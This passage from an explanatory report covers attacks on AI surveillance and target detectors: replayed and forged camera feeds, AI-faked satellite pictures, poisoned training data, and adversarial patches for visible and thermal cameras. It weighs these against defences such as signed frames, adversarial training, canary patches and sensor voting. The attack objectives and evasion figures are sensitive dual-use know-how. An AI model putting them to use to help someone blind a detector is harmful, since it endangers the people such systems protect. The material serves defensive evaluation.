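An adversary can insert false images between the camera and the detector, or plant them in an outside source that the defender trusts, such as a satellite image supplier. The detector then analyses a picture of something that did not happen at that place and time. Because the scene and the camera are untouched, inspecting the camera would not reveal the false images the way it would reveal film on a lens.

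Like fabricated footage, the computed overlays of van Lier and colleagues enter the system after the lens, but they cause the model to make errors on real footage. A model given fabricated footage can classify the picture correctly and still miss a real lorry, because the picture shows an empty road. Retraining the model on more images of lorries does not help, and a guard who opens the same feed also sees an empty road.

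| False images | Access the attacker needs | Likely error | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of an old recording | The camera's software or the link to the detector | Miss | Repeated frames, wrong times, old shadows, conflict with other sensors |
| Live footage with objects erased or added | The same, plus enough computing power to edit within seconds | Miss or false alarm | Traces of editing, conflict with other sensors |
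| Wholly synthetic video or pictures | The same link, or none if the defender uses public sources | Usually a false alarm | Traces of the generator, a watermark, a layout that matches no real place |
| Pictures planted in training data | The training data, or a public source from which the defender collects them | Whichever error the attacker planted | The planted pictures themselves, but nothing unusual in the live feed |

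### Replays and live edits

Researchers have demonstrated replay attacks on security cameras for more than a decade. *SurFi* (2019) cites a team at the 2013 Black Hat security conference that replaced a camera's live video with a harmless picture, such as one of an empty shop. At the DEF CON conference in 2015, another team looped live video by taking over the cable between a camera and the monitoring system. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a project to loop the feeds of three network cameras and study the evidence this leaves (Sandia, 2016). In 2019, according to SecurityWeek, the security company Forescout replaced a live feed with a recording. The camera had been sending its video unencrypted.

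An unmodified recording looks suspicious when the weather changes or somebody moves a chair, so the system in *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) adjusted the recording in real time to match changes in lighting and object positions. *Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information* (2022) considers an intruder who erases people from live indoor video or adds them to it. The camera sends its frames in groups lasting several seconds, and the intruder alters one group at a time.

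In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024), researchers fed false frames to a car's traffic-sign detector, which reported a stop sign that did not exist. They also tested several checks on the video stream to see which would detect the false frames.

| What the check examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Camera settings sent with each frame | No alert, because the false frames had the expected settings |
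| Frame numbers | Alert at the end of the attack, and a false alarm when the network lost some data |
| Time stamps | Alerts at the start and end |
| Difference between successive frames | Alert throughout, because all the false frames were identical |
| Overall colours and movement | Alerts at the start and end, when the scene changed abruptly |

Some of these traces came from shortcuts. The researchers had not updated the time stamps correctly, and they repeated a single picture, whereas a recording of a real scene varies from frame to frame. A loop of outdoor footage has a flaw that is harder to hide, because the shadows jump back whenever it restarts, and adjusting the brightness does not change their position. In a ten-minute loop, the sun moves about 2.5 degrees across the sky, five times its own width.

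A second sensor can expose even a flawless forgery. Both Wi-Fi studies compare the video with radio signals in the same room, which change when people move. If the signals indicate movement while the video shows an empty room, one of them is wrong. This check works only if the attacker has not also falsified the Wi-Fi readings, and both studies deal with indoor spaces. At an airfield, the video could be compared with radar, but an adversary can deceive radar too.

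These were all demonstrations, mostly on ordinary security cameras. None shows an adversary deceiving a military detection system in this way.

### Whether an intruder would bother

Zhang and colleagues at RAND set digital attacks aside because an intruder could do something more destructive, but they do not test whether an intruder would prefer destruction. They accept that the intruder could subtly alter data while keeping access to the network, and describe digital attacks as a large attack surface for AI systems.

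Destroying a surveillance network alerts its owner. Suppose an intruder gains D from one destructive attack and v from each use of false footage, and that the defender has a probability q of discovering the intrusion each time. The false footage lasts 1/q uses on average, so it is worth more if:

v / q > D

If q is 5 per cent, the intruder can expect 20 uses, so a destructive attack is the better choice only if it is worth more than 20 quiet ones. The intruder may also be able to do both, by altering pictures for months and then destroying the system.

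Altering footage unnoticed is especially useful to an attacker who needs to be at the site. A blank screen at an ammunition store may bring a patrol, which false footage of a locked door would avoid. Unlike sabotage, false footage can also make the defender act against a target the attacker chooses. The best-known precedent, which involved instruments rather than cameras, is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

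RAND's objection is stronger when intruders control the computer that runs the detector, because deleting an alert is much easier than forging video. Fabricated footage is useful mainly to intruders who can reach only the camera or its link, or who must also deceive a person watching the screen. The objection also applies better to a well-guarded military network than to power stations and dams, which often depend entirely on a live video feed for their security, according to the 2019 study of frame forging.

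### Public video and satellite pictures

An adversary can publish a false picture without breaking into any system. In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted satellite pictures that it claimed showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that researchers traced the false picture to a Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain taken the previous year. Somebody had altered the image with AI, but a row of parked cars was in exactly the same place in both versions.

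Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*, citing the Financial Times, reports that genuine pictures from the satellite company Planet Labs did show damage to the American radar. An analyst who took the forgery as proof that Iran had not hit the radar would therefore have been mistaken.

A month later, a picture of a burning American base in Kuwait spread online. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* found that the buildings shown matched none of the US bases it checked in Kuwait. The picture also contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output.

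On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users create altered satellite pictures from a typed request. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the nuclear weapons analyst Matt Korda shows a fake Russian missile silo he made with the tool beside a real one. Google withdrew the tool a day later after an outcry, which Brumfiel (2026) describes in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*. Korda writes that researchers quickly disproved Google's argument that anyone in doubt could check the pictures for a watermark. Watermark checks also cannot expose pictures from generators that do not add watermarks.

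Korda does not expect such pictures alone to influence targeting, and worries more about panic and public opinion. An armed force that buys pictures directly from a satellite company can compare them with those that appear online. When pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger appeared, the company Vantor compared them with its own satellite images, which helped show that the pictures were fake.

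This safeguard depends on recent pictures and a supplier that has not itself received false ones. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, Planet Labs lengthened the delay on its high-resolution images of the war region from four days to two weeks. The same article reports that photographs that were very likely AI-generated reached German newsrooms through a French photo agency, which had received them from another agency. Der Spiegel later removed several. A detection system that accepts every picture from an approved supplier could receive fakes the same way. However, none of these reports describes a fake that led an army or its software to act.

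### Pictures planted in training data

Public sources also matter for training. Developers often reuse existing collections, as SCOUT's engineers did, and an adversary who can add to a collection may be able to poison it.

Suppose an adversary alters 100 of the 10,000 lorry pictures in a training set, adding a white triangle to each lorry and deleting the box that marks it as an object. A model trained on the set may learn to ignore lorries with white triangles. If it still finds 95 per cent of other lorries, a test in which 1 per cent of lorries have triangles would show a detection rate of about 94 per cent, a drop unlikely to cause concern. If the adversary has also deleted the boxes around the lorries with triangles in the test pictures, the test would count these misses as correct.

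At the front, the adversary then needs only a white triangle. Checks on the live feed find nothing because the camera, the link and the picture are all genuine. The defender's best evidence is in the training data, if the developers kept it, where someone could notice the unmarked lorries.

An adversary who cannot change the labels has less control. They could publish fabricated pictures of a rocket launcher that does not exist and hope the defender labels them and trains a detector on them. That would mostly waste effort, unless the invented launcher resembled something harmless.

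### Finding forged satellite pictures

Software can look for traces that image generators leave, such as unusual textures or noise. Researchers have had little data for testing such software on altered satellite pictures. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) offered a prototype dataset of 60 pictures, half of them manipulated.

Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, built a set of 18,410 pictures at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They trained five forgery detectors on part of it, then tested them on pictures from familiar sources, fakes from new generators, and real pictures from collections new to the detectors.

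| Forgery detector | Fakes found, familiar generators | Fakes found, new generators | Real pictures accepted, familiar sources | Real pictures accepted, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 99% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 100% | 83% | 90% | 54% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 99% | 93% |
| SimLBR | 95% | 78% | 93% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 75% | 72% | 55% | 68% |

The four better detectors missed between 17 and 28 per cent of fakes from new generators. Co-Spy also rejected almost half of the real pictures from an unfamiliar source. A defender who starts buying images from a new satellite company could therefore get many false alarms without any attack.

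This problem is worse when forgeries are rare. If 10 of 10,000 pictures from a new source are fake, DINOv3-sup would find about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 700 real ones. Only about 1 per cent of its alerts would be correct, even though it was the best of the five at accepting real pictures from new sources.

A larger training set does not always produce a better detector. Arndt and colleagues also trained the detectors on three older sets and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real pictures accepted and the share of fakes found. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Detectors trained on a set of a million pictures averaged 63 per cent on the other sets. Those trained on the new set, which has about 2 per cent as many pictures but more varied ones, averaged 71 per cent. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained its detector on two of the older sets, one of which simulates military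 deception. In the Oak Ridge tests, detectors trained on either of those two sets alone scored between 45 and 77 per cent on the new pictures, so a high score on the older sets would be weak evidence of protection against modern forgeries.

An analyst also needs to know which part of a picture is false. Arndt and colleagues tested TruFor, a program that marks altered pixels. When trained on an older set of images, it had an F1 score of 0.95 on that set and 0.27 on theirs. Training it on their set instead gave 0.80 on theirs and 0.41 on the older one, so it still did badly on unfamiliar sources and types of manipulation. Objects copied from one part of a picture to another remained among the hardest to find, probably because the copied pixels come from the same sensor as their surroundings. This is a serious gap for military use, since a forger could make an airfield look full by copying one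 real aircraft.

### Finding forged video

Results for video vary even more. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. They gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. They compressed the real and fake clips with the same method so that detectors could not tell them apart by file type.

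Seven specialised detectors had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 per cent in earlier tests. The score is the chance that a detector rates a fake as more suspicious than a real video, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On the new clips, they averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent, depending on which generator made the fakes. When set to flag 5 per cent of real videos, they caught on average between 2.8 and 7.5 per cent of the fakes, about the same as flagging 5 per cent of all videos at random.

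General-purpose AI models did little better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of those tested, reached a balanced accuracy of about 63 per cent. GPT-5.5 labelled almost everything real, so it accepted over 99 per cent of real videos but detected less than 5 per cent of the fakes. Human reviewers identified 68.6 per cent of the fakes from open-source generators and 52.9 per cent of those from commercial ones.

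Detection became even harder when Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a video as it spreads on social media. The average share of fakes found by five versions of specially trained models fell from 46.0 to 1.4 per cent. Intelligence staff who collect public footage usually get it after it has been through this kind of process.

By contrast, *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026) reports a detector that correctly identified 96.3 per cent of fakes and 98.2 per cent of real videos in a test with seven generators that were not used in its training. The test included Kling 1.5 and Pika 1.5, which date from 2024, while Liang and colleagues used newer generators such as Seedance 2.0 and started every fake from a real frame. They did not test this detector. It might have done better than the ones they chose, but relying on that would be unwise without a test on the same clips.

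Two other studies show why high detection scores can mislead. *CoCoVideo* (2026) notes that most researchers who build a test set evaluate their method only on that set. Two of the five public sets it used contain only fake videos, so a detector that called everything fake would score 100 per cent on them. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) warns that some of the "unseen" generators in its own test belong to the same families as generators used in training. A detector trained on one version of a generator may detect videos from a later version more easily than videos from a completely different generator.

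Forgers can also attack the forgery detector. In 2020, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues at the University of California San Diego made small computed changes to fake videos of faces, and detectors then classified the videos as real. The changes survived video compression, which could have erased them. One version of the attack used full knowledge of the detector, and another worked without it.

None of these detectors catches replayed footage. A recording of yesterday's empty road contains no generated pixels, so even a perfect detector of synthetic video would not flag it.

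### What a signed picture proves

A camera can help the defender reject substituted footage by signing its output. The camera holds a secret key, ideally in a protected chip. For each frame, it computes a hash, a short string of numbers that changes if anyone alters a single pixel, and uses the key to sign it:

signature = Sign(secret key, Hash(frame, frame number, time))

The receiver recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. If the check succeeds, a device with that secret key signed the frame, and nobody has changed it since. This exposes synthetic frames and live edits made between the camera and the receiver, however realistic they look.

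To protect against replay, the signature must cover the frame number and time as well as the picture. A frame replayed from yesterday came from the right camera and is unaltered, so a signature on the picture alone would still be valid. The receiver can tell from the signed time that the frame is a day old. Gaps in the frame numbers show that frames are missing, though a poor radio link can also cause gaps, as lost data did in the car experiment.

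Signing also makes ordinary processing harder. If a relay station compresses the video to save bandwidth, the pixels change and the original signature no longer matches. The station can sign the new version, but the receiver must then trust the station as well as the camera. C2PA, an open standard that several camera makers have adopted, handles this by attaching a signed record of later edits to the photograph or video.

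An intruder who steals a camera's signing key, or controls the software that handles frames before they are signed, can get valid signatures for false frames. A missing signature is weak evidence of fabrication, because most genuine public video is unsigned. In training data, a valid signature on an image does not show that its label is correct, unless whoever checked the label also signed the label.

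A signature also cannot prove that the scene was real. A camera pointed at a screen will sign whatever the screen shows. A satellite company could validly sign its picture of the fighter jets painted on the ground at Kirovske, because the picture is an authentic record of the paint.

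## Defences and how attackers can answer them

Signing a camera feed protects images from tampering on their way to the detector, but it doesn't help when the camera films a real lorry with a deceptive pattern on it. Defences against such patterns change how the detector is trained, check each image or track for signs of an attack, or add sensors.

Most defences look good against patterns computed before the defence existed. A defence-aware attack, in which the attacker has a copy of the defended system and computes a new pattern against it, is a harder test. An army has to expect such attacks because an enemy can capture a drone with the software on board.

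### Training with patches on the objects

In adversarial training, a program computes the patch that most increases the detector's error, adjusts the detector's weights to reduce that error, and repeats both steps many times. It looks for the weights θ that give:

min over θ of E[ max over p of J(f(x with p), y) ]

Here J is the error of the detector f on a training picture x with the patch p, and y is the correct answer. The inner search for the worst patch is slow and can make training unstable. The trained detector may also do worse on ordinary pictures. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites one detector whose mean average precision fell by 36 per cent this way.

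One defence trains the detector on patches of random pixels instead of computed patches. The main test used street footage from the roof-sheet trial of Du and colleagues, which gave 780 pictures for training and 63 for testing. The YOLOv3 detector first trained on ordinary pictures of the street, then on copies in which each car had a random patch and everything outside the labelled boxes was black, so that it had to recognise cars without the surrounding road. A detector trained only on such pictures tends to report anything that is not black, so a last stage mixed the full pictures back in.

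The table shows the average confidence score that the detector gave to real cars as the team added each step.

| Training | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With random patches as well | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With black backgrounds as well | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
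| All stages | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The black backgrounds helped more than the random patches against the defence-aware attack, but they caused many false alarms. These cut average precision on unpatched pictures from 1.00 to 0.64 until the last stage restored it.

The average score of 0.62 is still above the usual threshold of 0.5. But the scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they were normally distributed, about 27 per cent of the cars would fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues also tried five variations of the attack. The best lowered the average to 0.48 by starting its search from random colours instead of the patch that had worked on the original detector. They report the variations separately, so combining several might work better.

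The team also printed a patch and stuck it on the roof of a real car. The original detector gave the car an average score of 0.01, an ordinarily trained one 0.38 and the defended one 0.75. The attacker who designed this patch did not know about the defence, so the outdoor test gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who did.

On ordinary pictures from the same camera, the defence lowered the detector's score by only a few hundredths of a point. The drop was much larger when the cars looked different from those in training. With palm-sized toy cars moving fast enough to blur, the defended detector averaged 0.65 without a patch, while the ordinarily trained one averaged 0.95. With a patch, the defended detector again scored far higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.23.

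### Finding the patch and covering it

Masking software looks for a patch, blacks it out and passes the rest of the picture to the detector. It can look for areas where the pixels are unusually unpredictable. If a share pᵢ of the pixels in a small window has brightness i, the window's entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

An image window showing only a plain car roof has an entropy near 0, and one in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of 8. Other methods train a network on example patches or compare how different parts of the picture respond to compression.

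Wang and colleagues tested one of the latter, PAD, on the street pictures. It raised the average score of patched cars only from 0.36 to 0.48. In a published example with two patched cars, PAD covered one patch, but the detector still missed that car. The researchers suspect that smooth patches and a nearby construction site made the patches look normal by comparison. Compressing the whole picture to remove fine detail gave a score of 0.42. Attackers already use smooth patterns, which survive compression.

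None of the rival defences scored above 0.30 when tested with a patch computed against the ordinarily trained detector. The patch's design did not account for masking or compression, so an attacker who accounted for them might lower the scores further.

A network trained to find patches can do very well against the attack methods it was trained on but fail against new ones. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called SAC on two attack methods and tested it on thousands of attacked images. Its F1 score was 0.828 for those two methods and 0.037 for new ones. It wrongly flagged only 0.4 per cent of ordinary images.

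An attacker who expects masking can make the patch harder to find. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, added two terms to the attacker's objective:

L = L(attack) + λ₁ · L(area) + λ₂ · L(texture)

The area term penalises large patches, and the texture term penalises patches that differ from the picture around them. In one example, a small patch of this kind made a detector label a car as a bus with 91 per cent confidence. Zhu and colleagues report that their patches can resist a patch detector, but they computed each one for a single digital picture. Masking software overlooks small, faint patterns, but these are also the patterns most likely to be lost in printing or when filmed by a distant camera, so an attacker in the field would have to choose between the risk of the patch being masked and the risk of it not working.

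### Test objects placed in the picture

An adversarial patch usually leaves the hidden object's box in the detector's raw output, with a score below the detection threshold. Feng and colleagues look for boxes that score between about 0.05 and that threshold. They then paste a small computed picture, which they call a defensive patch, in or beside each box and run the detector again.

One type of defensive patch, the canary, shows something unlikely in the scene, such as a zebra. A program computes the patch so that the detector finds the zebra in an ordinary picture but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the zebra, the software reports an attack. The other type, the woodpecker, counteracts the adversarial patch. If the detector finds a person after the woodpecker is added whom it missed before, the software also reports an attack.

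Together, the two types had an F1 score of 0.964 in tests that included attacks the team had not used to compute them. They need no change to the detector and took about a tenth of a second per image, but they also flagged 5.5 per cent of ordinary images. On video at ten frames a second, that false-alarm rate would produce a false warning about every two seconds if errors were independent from frame to frame, so a guard would need software that waits for several warnings before alerting them.

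Feng and colleagues then attacked their own defence with new patches. These got past a single canary at a fixed position in 338 of 488 images, and past a single woodpecker in 228. When the software chose at random among three canaries and two positions, or between two woodpecker positions, none of the 488 patches completely defeated the defence.

Choosing canary combinations at random helps most in video. A patch that beat five of the six combinations would pass a single frame 83 per cent of the time. If the software chose again for every frame, the patch would pass 30 frames in a row only 0.4 per cent of the time. The defender would still have to tell warnings in about one frame in six from the usual false warnings.

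An attacker can also try to push the hidden box's score below 0.05, so that the software never places a test object. In 40 trials, this required patches about as large as the object, while ordinary patches needed to be only about a fifth of its size. Feng and colleagues consider such large patches impractical. That is true of a cardboard square, but the clothing in Yan and colleagues' study and the vehicle pattern in Lou and colleagues' study already cover most or all of the object.

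### Methods with a proven guarantee

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no pattern within stated limits can hide a given object. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of the picture, each with a different part blacked out. If one of the black areas is certain to cover the attacker's whole patch, at least one copy will not show it. When the detector can find the object in every copy that might be the clean one, no patch of the permitted size can hide the object, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

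Wang and colleagues note that several patches, or one large patch, break ObjectSeeker's proven protection. When Feng and colleagues used ObjectSeeker to detect attacks, it wrongly flagged 28.2 per cent of ordinary images and took about 1.4 to 5 seconds per image, depending on the detector. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 40 to 140 metres in that time.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, runs the detector on many copies of the picture with random noise added and takes the median score. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s, and the attack changes the pixels by a total of ε, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The median under attack is then at least as high as this quantile of the scores without an attack:

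q = Φ(−ε / s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with s = 0.25, an attack of size 0.25 can lower the median score no further than the 16th percentile of the original scores. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels that shifts each of its 4,800 colour values by 0.5 has a size of 34.6. The percentile is then practically zero, so the method guarantees nothing useful against such a patch. It can also require running the detector thousands of times per frame. In the street tests, even a patch of random pixels lowered the smoothed detector's average score to 0.46.

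### Checking whether movement and size are plausible

PercepGuard, which Feng and colleagues tested for comparison, guesses an object's type from its bounding boxes alone and reports an attack if the detector's label disagrees. This is possible because the boxes around cars and pedestrians move and change size and shape differently as they cross the picture. In a test with 147 attacked sequences, in which a patch had made the detector label cars as pedestrians, PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781. Canaries and woodpeckers together scored 0.834.

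Software can also check whether a change in a person's apparent size implies a plausible speed. If the bounding box around a person shrinks to a quarter of its length, the person should be four times as far away. The printed umbrella of Xie and colleagues, which draws in drones that follow people, could shrink the box this much. A person who starts 12 metres away would then appear to be 48 metres away. If the change happens between two frames at 30 frames a second, the implied speed is more than 1,000 metres a second, and the software can reject the new box. An attacker who could shrink the box steadily over ten seconds would avoid this, because the implied speed would be only 3.6 metres a second, a jogging pace.

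These checks need a box to examine, so they do not help with an object that the detector never found. They also do not expose deceptions that use real movement, such as a decoy drone that flies much like an armed one, or people who cause tracking errors by changing their walking speed.

### Retraining after an attack

In RAND's radar test, retraining restored nearly all of the detector's lost accuracy on vehicles with reflectors, but nobody tested the retrained detector with the reflectors in different positions.

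Results from the patch finder SAC suggest that retraining may protect mainly against patterns already seen. SAC's F1 score was 0.996 on images with a patch from its training data, computed to deceive the detector YOLOv8. The score fell to 0.347 when Feng and colleagues used the same attack method and detector but computed a new patch for each image. Training on extra pictures without patches does not solve the problem either. In the street tests, training on local pictures with simulated weather raised the average score against the old patch from 0.14 to 0.36, but a new patch lowered it to 0.14 again.

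The defender stays exposed for the whole retraining cycle, and training the model is only one part of it. Somebody also has to notice the misses, obtain and label pictures, check that the new model has not lost other abilities and install it on every device. None of these studies timed that cycle. The attacker's computation is short by comparison. Feng and colleagues needed an average of 47 minutes on one graphics card to compute a patch against a fixed canary, though each patch was for a single image. An attacker in the field would also have to get hold of the retrained model, print the pattern and fit it to vehicles.

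If the defender needs R days to respond and the attacker changes the pattern every A days, the old model faces an unfamiliar pattern for this share of the time:

exposed share = R / A, or all of the time if R is larger than A

With a 14-day retraining cycle, an attacker who changes patterns every 60 days has the advantage 23 per cent of the time, and one who changes them every 10 days always has it. If an attacker can repaint often, training methods that also work against new patterns, as ARMOR partly does, are therefore more useful than quick retraining.

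### Whether several sensors are harder to fool

Engineers often add a second sensor on the assumption that an attacker would have to deceive both. Whether the attacker must do so depends on how the system combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose a camera and a thermal camera each miss 5 per cent of threats and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless objects, with independent errors.

If the system alerts when either sensor reports a threat, it misses only the threats that both miss:

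0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent

If the system raises an alarm when either sensor detects a threat, its false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent. If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent of threats but raises a false alarm on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent of harmless objects. With 9,990 harmless objects in the air, the "either" rule gives about 199 false alarms and the "both" rule about one.

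An attacker can exploit the weakness of each rule. The table includes a third sensor with the same error rates and shows what happens when the attacker hides a threat from one sensor or feeds one a false signal.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Misses with one sensor blinded | False signals to one sensor that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | 5% | 100% |
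| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 9.75% | 1.99% |

If both sensors must detect a threat to raise an alert, blinding either one hides every threat, so the second sensor gives the attacker another target. If either sensor can raise an alert, a false signal to one always does so. Compared with a single sensor, the "both" rule makes false alerts harder to cause but threats no harder, or even easier, to hide, while the "either" rule does the reverse. Requiring two of three sensors to agree better withstands an attack on any single sensor but needs more equipment.

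If the camera's picture goes white, a defender can notice the failure and have the system rely on the thermal camera alone, so that it misses 5 per cent of threats instead of all of them. A defender won't know to switch if a pattern hides the vehicle while the camera's picture still looks normal.

The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently. Fog, distance and clutter can affect both. If m is each sensor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is:

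m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the two sensors' misses raises the miss rate of the "either" rule from 0.25 to 1.2 per cent, almost five times as much. An attacker using a pattern that works on both sensors would create such a correlation deliberately.

### Patterns for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that a surface radiates. The power radiated per square metre is:

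j = ε · σ · T⁴

T is the surface's absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the material radiates. An attacker can therefore make a surface look colder by cooling it or covering it with a material of lower emissivity. Printed colours have little effect unless they change the temperature.

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used cold patches that stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours and radiate about 11 per cent less than skin at 33 °C. A program chose the patches' shape and layout using only the detector's confidence scores, so the attacker did not need the model. The shapes had smooth edges because the spread of heat and the low resolution of thermal cameras would blur a fine pattern.

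Hu and colleagues took 232 photographs of a person wearing the patches in a transparent raincoat, from 4.8 to 8.4 metres away. They report that YOLOv3 missed the person in 92.59 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise have detected them, though the results for the separate distances suggest a slightly higher total of about 95 per cent. The rate was 100 per cent up to 6 metres and fell to 85 per cent at 8.4 metres, as the person became smaller in the picture. A guard would want to spot an intruder from much farther away. The results also do not separate the effect of the patches' layout from the effect of covering a person with something cold.

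In digital tests with a layout computed for each detector, the attack's success rate on one set of thermal pictures ranged from 20 per cent against DETR to 90 per cent against Faster R-CNN. Switching to a design like DETR could help a defender, but not reliably. A related model, Deformable DETR, missed 23 per cent of people on the same pictures and 72 per cent on another set.

A fixed pattern that works in front of trees may fail in front of buildings. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a panel of 24 units whose emissivity changes with voltage while their temperature stays the same. The team, mostly from China's National University of Defense Technology, reports an average success rate of 76.55 per cent for fixed patterns in physical tests. Switching the pattern to suit the background achieved up to 91.55 per cent. The gain from switching may be smaller than these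 figures suggest, because the first is an average and the second is a best result.

A switchable panel would also make retraining less useful. With two states per unit, 24 units can show about 16.8 million patterns. Most would probably not deceive a detector, but if one that did stopped working, the attacker could switch to another pattern without building anything new.

### One pattern for both cameras

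Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, made a printed board that works on visible and thermal cameras together. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a coloured pattern also becomes a pattern of warm and cool areas. Their formula for the surface temperature is:

T = (α · G / (ε · σ) + T₀⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight and T₀ is the air temperature. The team photographed boards of many colours with both cameras and trained a small network to predict each colour's thermal brightness. With this network, the team could compute one pattern that lowered the scores in both pictures.

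In digital tests on drone footage with four detectors, the pattern hid 57.5 to 70.4 per cent of vehicles from the detector it was computed for, while random patches hid 2.4 to 11.2 per cent. The pattern hid 45 to 57 per cent of vehicles from other detectors.

The number of vehicles a system misses depends on how it combines the results from its two cameras. The pattern hid 69.2 per cent of vehicles from YOLOv5 in visible pictures and 73.8 per cent in thermal ones. A system that alerted if either camera found the vehicle would miss between 43 and 69 per cent, depending on how often both failed on the same vehicle. A system that required both cameras to find it would miss at least 73.8 per cent.

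For the physical tests, Long and colleagues fixed boards 1.2 metres square to car roofs and filmed them from drones. They report that the three boards worked from 10 or 20 metres up to 90 or 100 metres, as long as the car was turned no more than 50 to 60 degrees from the best angle. The maximum range is about three times that of the patches in RAND's desert trial, although the camera and lens also affect range. They do not give success rates or numbers of trials for these ranges, so we cannot tell how often the boards failed within them.

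A more basic limit is that the thermal half of the pattern depends on sunlight. By the formula, in sunlight of 500 watts per square metre, with air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, a black area (α = 0.9) would reach 84 °C and a white one (α = 0.2) 38 °C. Wind would make the real difference smaller. Long and colleagues argue that the effect lasts in cloudy weather. But at night, when a defender relies most on the thermal camera, G is zero, so both areas would approach the same temperature and the thermal half of the pattern would fade.

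*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this dependence by combining materials with different emissivities, such as polished aluminium (about 0.15) and ceramic (about 0.90). At the same temperature, the ceramic radiates six times as much heat as the aluminium, by day or night. In simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, the pattern succeeded in 53.5 to 59.0 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 to 21.4 per cent for an older design.

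They tested it only in simulation, and the real contrast could be much weaker. A surface that radiates poorly reflects well, so the camera also receives heat from the surroundings, at temperature Tₛ:

total = ε · σ · T⁴ + (1 − ε) · σ · Tₛ⁴

If the surroundings are as warm as the surface, the total of emitted and reflected infrared radiation is the same for every material, and the pattern disappears. Huang and colleagues assume that the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings, which is reasonable for a car that has just been driven but not for one parked overnight.

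A defender should therefore be careful about counting an ordinary camera and a thermal camera as two independent votes. If a system requires two of three sensors to agree, one board that deceives both cameras outvotes the radar. An alert whenever the radar alone reports a vehicle would prevent this, but it would also let a single false radar echo raise an alarm.

### Official testing programmes

Wang et al. and Feng et al. each designed the attacks used to test their own defences. Developers have less reason than an enemy to keep looking for an attack that works, so independent tests are valuable.

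In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme seeking defences that work against broad classes of attack instead of one known pattern. Its teams published Armory, a platform that runs different attacks and defences under the same conditions, and a library of attack and defence software. They also published test data, including the APRICOT photographs of printed patches. Other researchers can use these to attack a new defence without relying on its developers, although public models and photographs may differ greatly from those in military use.

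A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to test military systems more directly. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-equipped battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Such a team could measure what the academic studies leave open, such as how often a printed pattern still works after the defender retrains the detector. The public may never see results for particular systems, because an enemy could learn from them which attacks succeed.

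## What missed threats and false alarms lead to

A red team can measure how often a detector errs, but the harm from an error depends on what people and weapons do next. A miss may do no harm if a guard watching the same video sees the intruder. After a false alarm, the guard may lose only a few seconds opening the picture and recognising a heron.

### Misses that nobody is watching for

In RAND's hypothetical search, and in many schools, people review only what the software flags, so they can correct false alarms but not misses.

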